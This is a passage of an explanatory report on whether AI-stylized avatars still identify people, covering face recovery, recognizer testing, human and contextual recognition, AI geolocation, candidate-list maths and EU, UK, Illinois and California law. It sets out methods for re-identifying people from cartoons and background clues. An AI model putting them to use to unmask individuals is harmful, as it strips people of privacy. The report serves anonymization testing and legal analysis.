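The guesses also reflect the training data. The 2018 network tended to turn children and old people into young adults, who were more common in its training photographs. Shiri and colleagues also found skin and hair colour very hard to recover, because the styles had distorted them. In a follow-up, *Recovering Faces from Portraits with Auxiliary Facial Attributes* (2019), the user supplies a list of attributes along with the portrait, and changing the list changes the recovered face. Features that come from the list are evidence about the subject only if the user already knew them.

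Reconstructing a face can add wrong details that make recognition worse. Todt and colleagues found that for the eye bar, DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN and k-Same-Eigen, comparing altered pictures with each other worked better than recovering the face first. They concluded that a recognizer does better with no information than with badly reconstructed information.

A recovery test has to compare the recovered image with photographs of the person, preferably not the one that the app redrew, and with photographs of strangers. Visual quality and pixel similarity can't replace that comparison. The tester should also run the same recognizer on the cartoons before recovery to measure how much the recovery added.

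A searcher who doesn't have the original photo could generate several photographs from one cartoon and see which features change. Those features are guesses, but the ones that stay the same may also be wrong, since a network trained mostly on young adults can make the same mistake every time.

### Running the test with SEBA

The avatar company could build on *SEBA* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2024), an open Python framework for testing whether altered faces or recordings of a person's walk still identify people. It includes Pix2Pix, several tools for removing blur and noise, and the recovery network from *Fantômas*, and it can run recognizers such as ArcFace and Amazon's Rekognition. It has no artistic styles, but the company would only need to write a function that takes a photograph and returns the app's version.

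SEBA first separates the people whose pictures train the attack from those it will try to identify. It alters the pictures, then selects the people who are easiest to tell apart, so the result reflects the customers most at risk. It can then try to recover the original photos, though this step is optional. Finally, it divides the selected people's pictures into a gallery and a test set, so the search doesn't depend on finding the source photograph.

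Todt and colleagues demonstrated recovery on photos of 100 people altered with blur, eye bars and DeepPrivacy. Recognition worked better when they skipped recovery and trained the recognizer on altered pictures. The two tests also ranked blur and eye bars in opposite orders. The researchers recommend running both tests and judging each method by its worse result.

In the *Fantômas* experiments, no more than 15% of the people disguised by DeepPrivacy were identified after recovery. In the SEBA demonstration, which didn't use recovery, the recognizer identified more people behind DeepPrivacy's faces than behind the heaviest blur, and its accuracy was far above chance for every method. The two experiments used different groups of people, but they show that a failed recovery doesn't make a picture anonymous.

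Most of the company's work would be making the training pictures. The *Fantômas* training set has about 120,000 photographs of 4,500 people. At ten seconds per cartoon, roughly the speed of the website that supplied ToonerGAN's training pairs, one machine would take two weeks to convert them all to one style. The company could shorten this by running several machines, and a searcher with an ordinary account could start with fewer pictures.

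## What people and context give away

A woman's sister can recognize her in a cartoon without any software. A stranger may work out who she is from the street behind her or the account that posted the picture. Most of the tests so far cover neither case, because they crop the face and give it to software.

### Human recognition at different strengths

Yun and colleagues asked people which of two stylized faces matched a photograph. As the strength setting increased, accuracy fell faster for IP-Adapter than for InstantID and InfiniteYou. The researchers conclude that InstantID and InfiniteYou are inherently better at preserving identity, so a high strength setting protects users of those tools less.

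The results for single styles are imprecise. Three tools, ten styles and seven strengths make 210 combinations, so if the 4,315 valid answers were evenly spread, each combination had about 20. With so few answers, chance could easily shift a result by ten percentage points. The comparison between tools is more reliable, with about 200 answers per tool at each strength.

Guessing inflates all these figures. If a participant truly recognizes the person in a share k of the questions and guesses in the rest, then:

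accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

An accuracy of 90% therefore means real recognition in 80% of questions, and an accuracy of 70% means 40%. Even the 40% may be too high, because viewers can sometimes answer correctly from gender alone. Suppose a drawing hides everything about a person except gender, and the wrong face belongs to a random stranger. In half of the questions the genders differ, and the viewer answers correctly. In the other half the viewer guesses and is right half the time, so accuracy reaches 75% without any recognition. This is why Yun and colleagues trained StyleID only on pictures made at settings where accuracy was above a high threshold, such as 90%. Gender still helps a searcher, since it cuts the list of possible people roughly in half.

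People are not very good at matching strangers' faces, even in ordinary photographs. When shown two photographs side by side, they typically judge correctly whether both show the same person 80% to 90% of the time, according to *Face masks versus sunglasses*, and less often if the photographs come from different times and places. *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching* describes a harder test, in which observers compared one face with a line-up of ten. Their error rate was 30%, even though all the photographs were taken on the same day, in good light and from the front. People scored 92% on ToonerGAN's cartoons, which is above the usual range for photographs, so the shared hairstyle, pose and background probably helped them a good deal.

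### People who know the face

People are much better at recognizing faces they know. In an experiment described in *More than a sum of parts*, participants matched photographs to poor-quality security camera images. Those who personally knew the people shown were right about 90% of the time, and those who didn't were significantly less accurate on the same images. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* recounts a 2011 experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, who asked people to sort everyday photographs of Dutch celebrities by person. Dutch participants, who knew the faces, correctly sorted the photographs into two people. British participants, who didn't know the faces, split one person into several.

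Familiarity should also help people recognize stylized faces, since stylization is one more way for a face to vary. The closest test, *Avatars with faces of real people*, put 3D scans of real faces on virtual-reality avatars. Observers identified about 88% of the familiar people from the avatars and 92% from photographs. They recognized the photograph but not the avatar only 5% of the time. The avatars copied faces faithfully, so people would probably recognize fewer faces from cartoons, but the result shows that computer rendering alone doesn't make a face anonymous.

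People can also recognize a face they know from only part of it. *Visual exposure to masked faces* reports that face masks lowered recognition accuracy by about 10% for people the participants knew personally and about 16% for famous people. Many experiments use celebrities in place of friends, so they may underestimate how well a friend can recognize someone.

In *Identity in the spotlight*, Searston and Carragher (2026) showed observers pieces of a face through four small circular windows. One window showed part of one photograph, and the other three showed different features from a second photograph. Observers still judged better than chance whether the pieces belonged to the same person. They did better with familiar faces, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the positions of the windows. So the arrangement of features seems to matter when people judge a face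 they know. Neural style transfer keeps that arrangement, while toonification alters it.

Exaggerating a face seems to help strangers recognize it more than it helps friends. In a study for *CariGANs* (2018), participants tried to recognize the people in caricatures, with 28 responses to each question. They did best with hand-drawn caricatures, better than with the photo-like output of CycleGAN, a general tool for turning one kind of image into another. The researchers guessed that professional artists are good at exaggerating the most distinctive features. *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions* reports that exaggerating the shape of a face helped with unfamiliar faces but not with familiar ones, perhaps because people who know a face hardly need help. A caricature app could therefore make its users easier for strangers to recognize.

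### Cartooning as a privacy filter for video

Some researchers have used cartooning to protect people in video. Video is harder to anonymize than a still photo because movement helps recognition. Lander, Bruce and Hill found in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring* that people could still identify some famous faces in pixelated or blurred television clips, and did better when the face moved. An animated avatar may likewise reveal more than a still one.

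Erdélyi, Barát and colleagues built a cartoon filter for surveillance cameras (*Adaptive Cartooning for Privacy Protection in Camera Networks*, 2014). It blurs each frame slightly, merges areas of similar colour into flat patches, and then restores the strong edges. They applied it to the whole frame because face detectors sometimes miss a face, and a single missed frame can reveal who someone is for the rest of the recording. A company that cartoons only the faces it detects can expose people in the same way.

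In tests, cartooning hid people from Eigenfaces, the strongest of three simple recognizers, about as well as blurring did at the same setting, and kept the picture more usable. But the tests covered only 12 people, and all three recognizers were far weaker than ArcFace, so the result is weak evidence about whether the filter would protect anyone today.

Hassan, Hasan and colleagues (2017), in *Cartooning for Enhanced Privacy in Lifelogging and Streaming Videos*, went further by replacing objects with clip art. Their software first flattens the picture into patches of colour, then blends the result with the original:

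output = α × original + (1 − α) × flattened

A larger α makes the video more realistic and leaves in more private detail. The software then looks for objects such as bottles and televisions and covers them with matching clip art. It also blurs faces and draws cartoon features on them. To let viewers follow the action, it groups the faces by person and gives each person their own cartoon eyes. This amounts to pseudonymization, because anyone who identifies a person in one scene can use the eyes to track them through the rest of the video.

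The filter hid details of objects well. None of the 85 participants could identify the brand of a drink or what was on a television, although between 91% and 100% correctly named the activity in each of four clips. The evidence that it hides people's identities is weaker. In a clip of a video call, Hassan and colleagues cartooned everything except the main speaker. Of the participants, 95% thought they would recognize the speaker if they knew them, and 27% thought the same of the cartooned person in the background. The participants were strangers to both people, so they were guessing what they would notice if they knew them. One participant said the cartoon faces made them look harder for signs of what the people really looked like.

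*Is cartoonized life-vlogging the key to increasing adoption* describes two studies of footage from wearable cameras, one with 60 people online and one with 49 who wore a camera for a day. Cartooning significantly reduced privacy concerns, particularly among bystanders in sensitive situations, and 90% of participants could still verify what was going on. Neither result measures whether anyone could identify the people in the footage. The second suggests a risk, since a viewer who can tell what someone was doing, and perhaps where, can use that to narrow down who it was.

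### Clues outside the face

Erdélyi and colleagues note that hiding the face is often not enough, because clothes and carried items can also identify a person. In *Effectiveness and Users’ Experience of Obfuscation as a Privacy-Enhancing Technology*, Li, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2017) measured how much the rest of the body helps viewers identify someone. They showed 271 people photographs of small groups, with an arrow pointing at one person. Participants had to find that person among three full-body ID photographs or answer "none of the above". The table gives the share of correct answers.

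| What covered the person | Face only | Whole body |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 77% |
| Blur | 64% | 67% |
| Avatar | 47% | 33% |
| Solid box | 41% | 20% |

When a box covered the whole body, participants did no better than chance, which was 25% with four possible answers. When the face was covered but the body was visible, they were right 41% of the time, so the body and clothes helped considerably. Those clues would probably have helped more among random strangers, because the researchers had chosen the other ID photographs to resemble the person, for instance in build, hairstyle or skin colour.

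The avatar in this experiment was a stock cartoon figure that kept gestures and expressions but no likeness, so the results apply more to replacing a face than to redrawing one. Li (2020), in *Investigating Obfuscation as a Tool to Enhance Photo Privacy*, repeated the test with strangers and with celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey. Participants recognized celebrities more often than strangers in unaltered photographs (90% against 77%) and blurred ones (78% against 67%), but less often behind an avatar (27% against 39%). Li attributes this to the ID photographs, which revealed whether the hidden person was famous and led participants to look for a celebrity's familiar facial features, which the avatar didn't have. A generic cartoon face can therefore prevent recognition even by people who know the real face, at least when they don't also know the person's build and clothes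 as a relative would.

*Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* (2007) describes a similar limit for pixelation. Pixelating a larger area or using coarser pixelation made familiar people harder to identify, but no setting was completely effective, and viewers partly compensated by using other visible information.

Software can use the same clues. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2015) describes a system that names people in photo albums by combining the face with other evidence, such as gender, age and scene, which reduces the number of possible people. In an example from the 2017 paper of the same title, the system failed to recognize a surfer in an unusual pose from her head and body, but succeeded once it also considered attributes of this kind. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (2016) trains a recognizer on the body and scene for photos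 in which someone has hidden the head entirely. The recognizer needs about ten labelled pictures per person, which many people have on a social network.

How many of these clues survive stylization depends on how the tool uses the photograph. A generator that receives only a face embedding has to invent the room and the clothes. Neural style transfer or a general image assistant can carry over a distinctive coat, the outline of a tattoo or the people standing next to the subject. A tattoo is especially revealing because few other people have the same one. Identifying a friend in the picture can narrow the search to people that friend knows. Text such as a name badge or a shop sign may come out garbled, but a searcher often needs only a few legible letters.

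Protecting a photograph therefore means checking more than the face. *Imago Obscura* (2025) presents an AI editing tool that does this. In one example, a user wants to share a protest photograph. The tool warns about the face, clothing and location, then replaces the face with a generated one and changes the clothes.

Redrawing a photo does not by itself remove the time, camera model and GPS coordinates that its file may record. Whether the cartoon keeps them depends on how the app writes the new file. *Faceless Person Recognition* notes that researchers have also matched photographs to the camera that took them, using either the file or the sensor's faint noise pattern. A tool that generates every pixel anew probably destroys that pattern, but a light filter may not.

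Captions and account names can identify someone without any image analysis. If the woman posts her cartoon under her own name, its similarity score is irrelevant. The avatar company's folder could contain similar clues, such as file names, upload times, account numbers and users' prompts. A searcher would learn a good deal from a prompt like "me and my sister outside our bakery" even if the drawing were unrecognizable.

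### Finding the place

A photo's background used to reveal its location mainly to people who knew the area, but vision-language models, which are AI models that take both images and text, can now help strangers work it out. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested how well 25 models could locate images from four datasets. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media.

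Other work suggests that the models do even better with help. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 located privacy-sensitive photographs far more accurately than people without special training, and that a simulated attacker improved the predictions by giving the model contextual clues. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent that combines a model's reasoning with external tools, and reports the clearest gains on difficult images. Models released since then are probably better.

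All of these tests used photographs, so they don't show how well a model could locate a scene redrawn as a cartoon, but the kinds of evidence involved give some indication. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers told a model to combine several analyses of a picture and give the most weight to concrete evidence such as landmarks, text, architecture, road signs, vegetation and terrain. A painted skyline can still have the right towers in the right order, and a mountain keeps its outline, but tree species and the wording of small signs are more likely to disappear. Stylization would therefore probably make the picture harder to locate, but not impossible unless the tool replaced the background.

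### How the list of candidates changes a match

A town, an employer or a circle of friends rarely identifies one person, but it shortens the list of people whose photographs the searcher has to compare with the cartoon. Suppose the woman is on a list of N people, and the searcher compares her cartoon with a photograph of each. The recognizer accepts the right person with probability TPR and each of the others with probability FPR. The chance that a given match is right is then:

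chance that a match is right = TPR / (TPR + FPR × (N − 1))

StyleID had a true positive rate of 90% on the main set of StyleBench-H, at a false positive rate of 1%. If one of 10 candidates is the right person, about 91% of matches would be correct at those rates (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01 × 9)). The table also gives results at a stricter threshold, where the false positive rate is 0.1% and the true positive rate is 85%.

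| People on the list | Match is right, 1% FPR | Match is right, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.08% |

In a list of a million, about 10,000 strangers pass the looser threshold along with the woman, so a match on its own is almost useless. At an FPR of 0.01%, StyleID's TPR was 0.83, though StyleBench-H is too small to measure such a low FPR well. Even at that threshold, a match in a list of a million would be right less than 1% of the time.

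Even a poor recognizer is useful when the list of candidates is short. ArcFace had a TPR of only 0.37 on the pictures from MTG and FLUX.2, so it would miss most true matches. But when it reported a match among 10 candidates, the match would be right about 81% of the time. Hanisch and colleagues saw the same effect with other disguises when they tested with fewer people.

Context can quickly shorten the list of candidates. In an invented example, a cartoon shows a woman in her thirties, and the searcher knows that she lives in a city of a million people. If 70,000 women there are in their thirties, a StyleID match at 1% FPR is right about 0.1% of the time. If the drawing also shows the uniform of a particular hospital, where 300 women of that age work, a match from the same recognizer at the same threshold is right 23% of the time. If the caption also mentions night shifts on the children's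 ward, which leaves 20 women, that rises to 83%.

The calculation assumes that she is on the list, but the uniform might be a costume, or the image model might have added it. If there is only an even chance that she is among the 20 women, a match is right about 70% of the time. The formula also assumes that the women on the list resemble her no more than random strangers do, which is unlikely for 20 women of the same age. If 5% of them, rather than 1%, falsely matched at the same threshold, a match would be right only 49% of the time, even if she were certain to be on the list.

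Several avatars of the same person help the searcher. If the searcher required two avatars to match and the errors were independent, the FPR would fall from 1% to 0.01% and the TPR from 0.90 to 0.81. On a list of 1,000 people, a match would then be right 89% of the time instead of 8%. The errors are not independent, because a woman who resembles the subject in watercolour will often resemble her in anime too, so the true figure lies somewhere between the two. Avatar apps commonly produce many pictures of each customer, and if the company's files group them by account, a searcher who obtains those files can compare all the pictures at once.

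## Whether transformed photos are still personal data in law

When the avatar company calls its cartoons anonymized, it is also making a legal claim, because data protection law in the EU and the UK applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. If the cartoons are personal data, the company needs a legal basis for keeping them and training on them, has to tell customers what it is doing, and generally has to hand over or delete a customer's pictures when she asks. Illinois and California regulate different things, so the same cartoon can be restricted in one place and unrestricted in another.

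### The EU definition

Article 4(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This definition doesn't require an image to be realistic. In *Ryneš*, a 2014 case about a home security camera, the EU's Court of Justice held that a recorded image of a person is personal data if the person can be identified from it. The same reasoning fits a drawing from which a person can be identified.

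A picture relates to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A portrait usually relates to its subject through its content, and an avatar also does so through its purpose, because the customer ordered it to represent her. Even a cartoon that resembles no one could relate to her if it is stored in her account. Disputes about stylized portraits will therefore mostly be about whether the person is "identifiable".

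The test in Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages that courts use to interpret the GDPR, covers all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the company or another person to identify someone, directly or indirectly. Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation* quotes the relevant factors, which are the cost and time of identification, the technology available when the company processes the data, and technological developments. The EU's Court of Justice has added that a means doesn't count if the law prohibits the identification, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

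Cost and time favour the searcher, since StyleID is free to download and its makers trained it on one graphics card. The reference to technological developments also counts against the company, because if it keeps its cartoons for years, it has to expect recognizers to improve.

The GDPR generally forbids scanning strangers' faces to identify them, so the company might argue that nobody is reasonably likely to do it. This argument is strongest when the party who might identify the woman is a law-abiding firm in the EU. It is weaker in other cases, because a sister who recognizes her by eye breaks no law, the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, and police forces work under separate rules.

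In a 2014 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later replaced, turned Recital 26 into three questions: whether someone could still single out an individual, link records about the same individual, or infer information about them. A folder of cartoons does poorly on all three. Each picture shows one customer, so singling out is easy unless the tool makes many faces identical, as k-Same does. A searcher may be able to use StyleID to link one customer's pictures, and people could usually tell the subject's gender even from ToonerGAN's cartoons.

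If the data fails one of the three questions, the company has to assess the risk of identification in detail, but the data is not automatically personal.

### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one organization and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced each commenter's name with an alphanumeric code, kept the information matching codes to names, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

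Several authors complained that the SRB had not told them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed that Deloitte had received personal data. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, and the EDPS appealed.

The Court of Justice of the EU set aside the annulment and sent the case back. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the judges nevertheless agreed with the General Court that pseudonymized data is not always personal data for everyone. Replacing names with codes can prevent others from identifying who wrote the comments, so the data may not be personal for them. But the SRB's duty to inform the commenters depended on its own position when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

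The case concerned the regulation that binds EU institutions. The judges noted that it defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR, so the ruling also applies to companies.

According to the judgment text published by Lexploria, a legal research service, the comments remain personal data for the SRB because it can still match them to their authors. They could cease to be personal data for Deloitte only if it cannot undo the protective measures and those measures actually stop it from identifying the authors by other means, such as "cross-checking with other factors".

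Cross-checking is a much bigger problem for cartoons than for written comments. Without the SRB's records, a reader of a comment would usually have to guess the author from its content. A cartoon drawn to preserve a likeness contains the identifying detail itself, so anyone with face recognition software and the right photograph can check who it shows. The GDPR defines pseudonymization as processing after which nobody can attribute the data to a person without additional information that the company keeps separately. The company doesn't control photographs that customers have posted online, so a recognizable cartoon may not even qualify as pseudonymized.

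### The strict and the holder-relative readings

On the strict reading, data is personal for everyone if somebody can realistically identify the person. On the holder-relative reading, it is personal only for those who can identify the person themselves or could reasonably get the means to do so.

The EDPS (2025) argued for something close to the strict reading in its pleading. It noted that Recital 26 refers to identification by the company "or by another person" and doesn't limit who that person may be. If only the recipient's abilities counted, a company could anonymize data too easily, by giving the names to one firm and everything else to another. The data's status would also change with each new recipient, and no sender can foresee what all of them will be able to do. The EDPS added that companies should have to prove that the risk of identification is insignificant, since regulators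 can't reproduce every company's software and AI tools.

The EDPS conceded that if any conceivable route to identification were enough to make data personal, every dataset would be personal and the law would be unenforceable.

The judges started from the definition of personal data, under which the law applies only if a person is identified or identifiable. A regulator therefore has to examine whether someone is, and can't settle the question by showing that a list of names exists somewhere. The judges also described pseudonymization as a protective measure, not part of the definition. *Pseudonymised data in clinical trials*, a commentary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the approach to earlier rulings. In *Breyer*, an internet address was personal data for a website operator that had the means to identify the visitor. In *Scania*, a vehicle identification number became personal data once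 an independent operator could link it to an owner.

There is also a practical argument for a narrower definition of personal data. Suppose a research lab holds thousands of unnamed cartoons and the woman asks it to delete hers. The lab would have to work out which one she is, perhaps by scanning her face, which would reduce her privacy. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership argues in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) that an overly broad definition draws limited compliance resources away from the risks that matter to people. Supporters of a broad definition can answer that the GDPR already relieves organizations of some duties when they can't identify the person, while still covering the data.

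Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as a win for the holder-relative side. That is right for data that reaches a single, known recipient, but it matters less once a cartoon is public, because anybody may then hold it. The EDPS cited *OC*, a 2024 ruling about a press release that did not name the person it concerned. The Court of Justice considered what readers of the release, including journalists, could work out, and found that the General Court had wrongly treated the risk of identification as insignificant. The two readings therefore lead to nearly the same result for a folder of avatars posted online.

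Under the strict reading, the company has to find out what the best realistic attacker could do by testing with a recognizer trained on images in its own style, trying to recover the photographs, and asking people who know the subjects whether they recognize them. Under the holder-relative reading, it also has to know what photographs and context the holder has, because a matching method that is usually right among ten candidates is almost useless among a million. The same cartoon could therefore be personal data for the woman's employer and anonymous for a laboratory abroad.

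### The proposal to change the definition

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in Article 4(1) so that it depends on who holds the information. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the draft added three sentences to the definition. Under the first, information would not be personal for everyone merely because one organization could identify the person. Under the second, it would not be personal for an organization that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Under the third, it would not become personal for that organization merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

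Under that last sentence, once the avatar company had deleted the photographs and could no longer identify its customers, the cartoons would not have counted as personal data in its hands, even if it had passed them to a firm with a large face gallery.

The member states rejected the change, removing it in a draft dated 20 February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for negotiators, instead proposed an Article 29a on pseudonymization. The article would move the "means reasonably likely" test from the recital into the binding text and call for an EDPB opinion on when pseudonymization stops others from identifying people.

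The June version of Article 29a also included the main point of the SRB ruling. The country chairing the talks accepted in a note on that version (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026) that a "subjective" definition would spare companies some obligations. But it warned that whether data counted as personal would then depend on each company's capabilities and internal arrangements, which would fragment the law and make supervision harder.

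Supporters of the Commission's version objected. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said that by May the governments had deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including the holder-relative test, and complained that regulators' interpretations had turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

The governments' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October 2026 but settled on a common position on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the existing definition of personal data stays and an amendment sets standards for pseudonymization, while Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a relative definition backed by a new article. Both descriptions would fit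 the June version, which left the definition in Article 4(1) unchanged and used Article 29a to address how the status of data depends on who holds it.

None of this is law yet. Talks on a final text can begin only when the European Parliament has a position, and in late October it had not voted on one or set a date to do so. Members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading the work, said in July that the definition of personal data should stay as it is (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The current definition and the SRB ruling therefore still apply to a folder of cartoons in late 2026.

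### Three holders under EU law

Whether the woman's cartoon is personal data depends largely on what its holder has kept.

| Holder | Strict reading | Holder-relative reading | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with photo and cartoon | Personal | Personal | Records linking the two |
| Company that deleted the photo | Personal if anyone can realistically identify her | Personal if the company can | Remaining records; tests with an adapted recognizer |
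| Third party with only the cartoon | Personal if anyone can realistically identify her | Personal if the third party can | Its photographs, context and likely candidates |

A company that keeps both the photograph and the cartoon is in the SRB's position. Even if no recognizer can match a ToonerGAN cartoon to the person it shows, the cartoon is still personal data for the company if a file name or account number links it to the original selfie. If the company plans to share the cartoon, it must tell the person when it collects the photograph, even if the recipient could never identify them.

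Deleting the selfie helps only if nothing else connects the woman to the cartoon, so the company would also have to remove account numbers, prompts, upload records, backups and any stored embedding. The main remaining issue would then be the likeness itself, which the company could use to identify her more easily than a stranger could. It knows who its customers are, so it has a short list of candidates, and many of them will have public profile photographs. If she returns to the app and uploads a new selfie, the company can compare the cartoon with that. A company that draws faithful likenesses would find it hard to show that the risk of identification is insignificant.

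Suppose a third party, such as a small laboratory, receives only the image files without names or metadata, has no face gallery, and promises by contract not to identify anyone. Under the SRB ruling, it has a reasonable case that the cartoons are not personal data for the laboratory, particularly if they show faces without backgrounds. A social network with millions of named photographs would have a very weak case for the same files because it can cross-check them against those photographs. Promising not to do so would reduce the risk, but the judges asked whether the measures actually prevent identification.

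### When a portrait becomes biometric data

Biometric data is a narrower category. Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines it as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Under Recital 51, photographs qualify only when processed by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. A cartoon stored in a folder is therefore not biometric data, even if it is plainly personal data, but an embedding that a searcher computes from it to find the woman's name is biometric data.

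Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Stylizers such as InstantID use a face recognizer to compute an embedding, which they need to draw the likeness. The embedding can identify the customer, so it probably meets the definition of biometric data. The company can argue that it computed the embedding to make a picture and not to identify anyone, so the prohibition does not apply. That argument becomes much weaker if the company stores the embedding and uses it to recognize returning customers.

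The same rules complicate the tests the company should run. To match customers' cartoons to their photographs, a recognizer has to scan identifiable people's faces, and the company can't assume customers agreed to that when they ordered avatars. It could avoid the problem by testing its app on photographs of volunteers who give explicit consent. Some of the training pictures could be computer-generated faces.

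### The UK

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data after leaving the EU. According to *IT and data*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says data can count as effectively anonymized in a recipient's hands if the recipient doesn't have the means to re-identify people and isn't reasonably likely to get them. The firm notes that the guidance doesn't explicitly address whether the duty to inform people still applies to pseudonymized data, a point the Court of Justice settled for the EU.

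The ICO also recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who starts with no prior knowledge, wants to identify someone in the data, and uses the internet, public records and ordinary enquiries. The ICO doesn't assume that the intruder has specialist skills or equipment, or will break the law.

For a cartoon, the result depends on what now counts as a specialist skill. Training a recognizer on a style still takes some expertise, but running StyleID takes a few lines of code, which an AI assistant can write. The intruder would still need a photograph to compare with the cartoon, which is easy to find if a uniform or shop sign has already suggested a name. The woman's sister, who knows her face, doesn't fit the description of the intruder, so the company has to consider friends and relatives separately.

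The results for the three holders are much the same as under the SRB ruling. The company that keeps both pictures holds personal data, and the company that deleted the selfie has to show that identification is no longer reasonably likely. The laboratory can treat the cartoons as anonymous if a motivated intruder with its resources could not identify anyone from them. If it publishes them, it has to consider whether members of the public could identify the people shown.

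### Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers "biometric identifiers", a closed list that includes a "scan of hand or face geometry", and this definition doesn't depend on whether a picture is anonymous. Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person in writing and get a written release. It must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the identifier once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as a single violation.

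Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act defines "biometric identifier" to exclude photographs, and "biometric information" to exclude information derived from them. Companies that scanned faces in uploaded pictures argued that these exclusions protected them. In 2016, in a case against Facebook, a federal judge in California read "photographs" as meaning paper prints. Facebook later settled that case for $650 million. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Illinois reasoned that a face template is itself a scan of face geometry, and that the list of identifiers doesn't limit how a company obtains the scan.

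The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, narrowed the law's reach in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Facebook had computed "face signatures" for everyone in an uploaded photo, including people without accounts. The court held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone and that these signatures could not, partly because nobody could recover information about the person from the numbers. This reasoning is weaker for ArcFace embeddings, because ArcFace was built to tell people apart and researchers have generated recognizable faces from stored embeddings, as in *DiffMI*.

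Liability therefore depends mainly on how the app made the cartoon. An app that feeds a face embedding into its generator has arguably scanned the customer's face geometry, while neural style transfer has no such step. In 2023, Illinois users sued Prisma Labs over the avatars in its Lensa app, but a federal judge sent the dispute to arbitration, so the court did not decide the question.

A company that keeps both the selfie and the cartoon may have a legal problem with any embedding it made or stored, but not with the pictures themselves. Deleting the selfie doesn't excuse a scan the company made without a written release. A third party that only stores the cartoons has scanned nobody. If it runs a recognizer on them, it computes an embedding of a drawn face, and the rulings on photographs don't settle whether doing so scans the woman's own face geometry. Under the *Zellmer* test, the StyleID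 results would be strong evidence that the embedding can identify her.

### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines "deidentified" information as information that can't reasonably be used to infer information about a particular consumer, or otherwise be linked to one. A company holding such information must also take reasonable measures to keep it deidentified, publicly commit not to re-identify anyone, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. The CCPA applies only to larger businesses, such as those that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million or that buy, sell or share the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households.

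Like EU law, this definition depends on whether someone could realistically link the image to a person, but it also requires promises from the company. A company that never made the public commitment could fail even if its cartoons were impossible to match, and a promise not to identify people doesn't deidentify portraits that are easy to match.

A company that keeps the selfie next to the cartoon can link the two, so the cartoon is not deidentified. If it deletes the selfie and all the records, it still has to show by testing that nobody could reasonably link the pictures to customers, and then make the commitment. A third party needs a contract with the company and has to follow the same rules. Posting the folder publicly online would be hard to reconcile with the definition, because the company can't easily bind unknown downloaders by contract.

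California's definition of biometric information is broader than the Illinois list because it includes images of a face from which someone could extract a faceprint, as long as the company uses or intends to use them to establish identity. A cartoon could therefore qualify before anyone scans it, if a company collected it to work out who it shows.

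## Training a model on transformed photos, and the alternatives

If the avatar company trains an image model on its folder of cartoons, the model may retain a customer's face. Deleting the cartoons afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

### The photo, the cartoon and the pair

A developer can train a model on the uploaded photos, the stylized pictures, or pairs of the two. The model learns what faces look like from the photos and learns a style from the stylized pictures. Training on pairs teaches it to turn a photo into a stylized picture, which is what the maker of a stylizer needs most.

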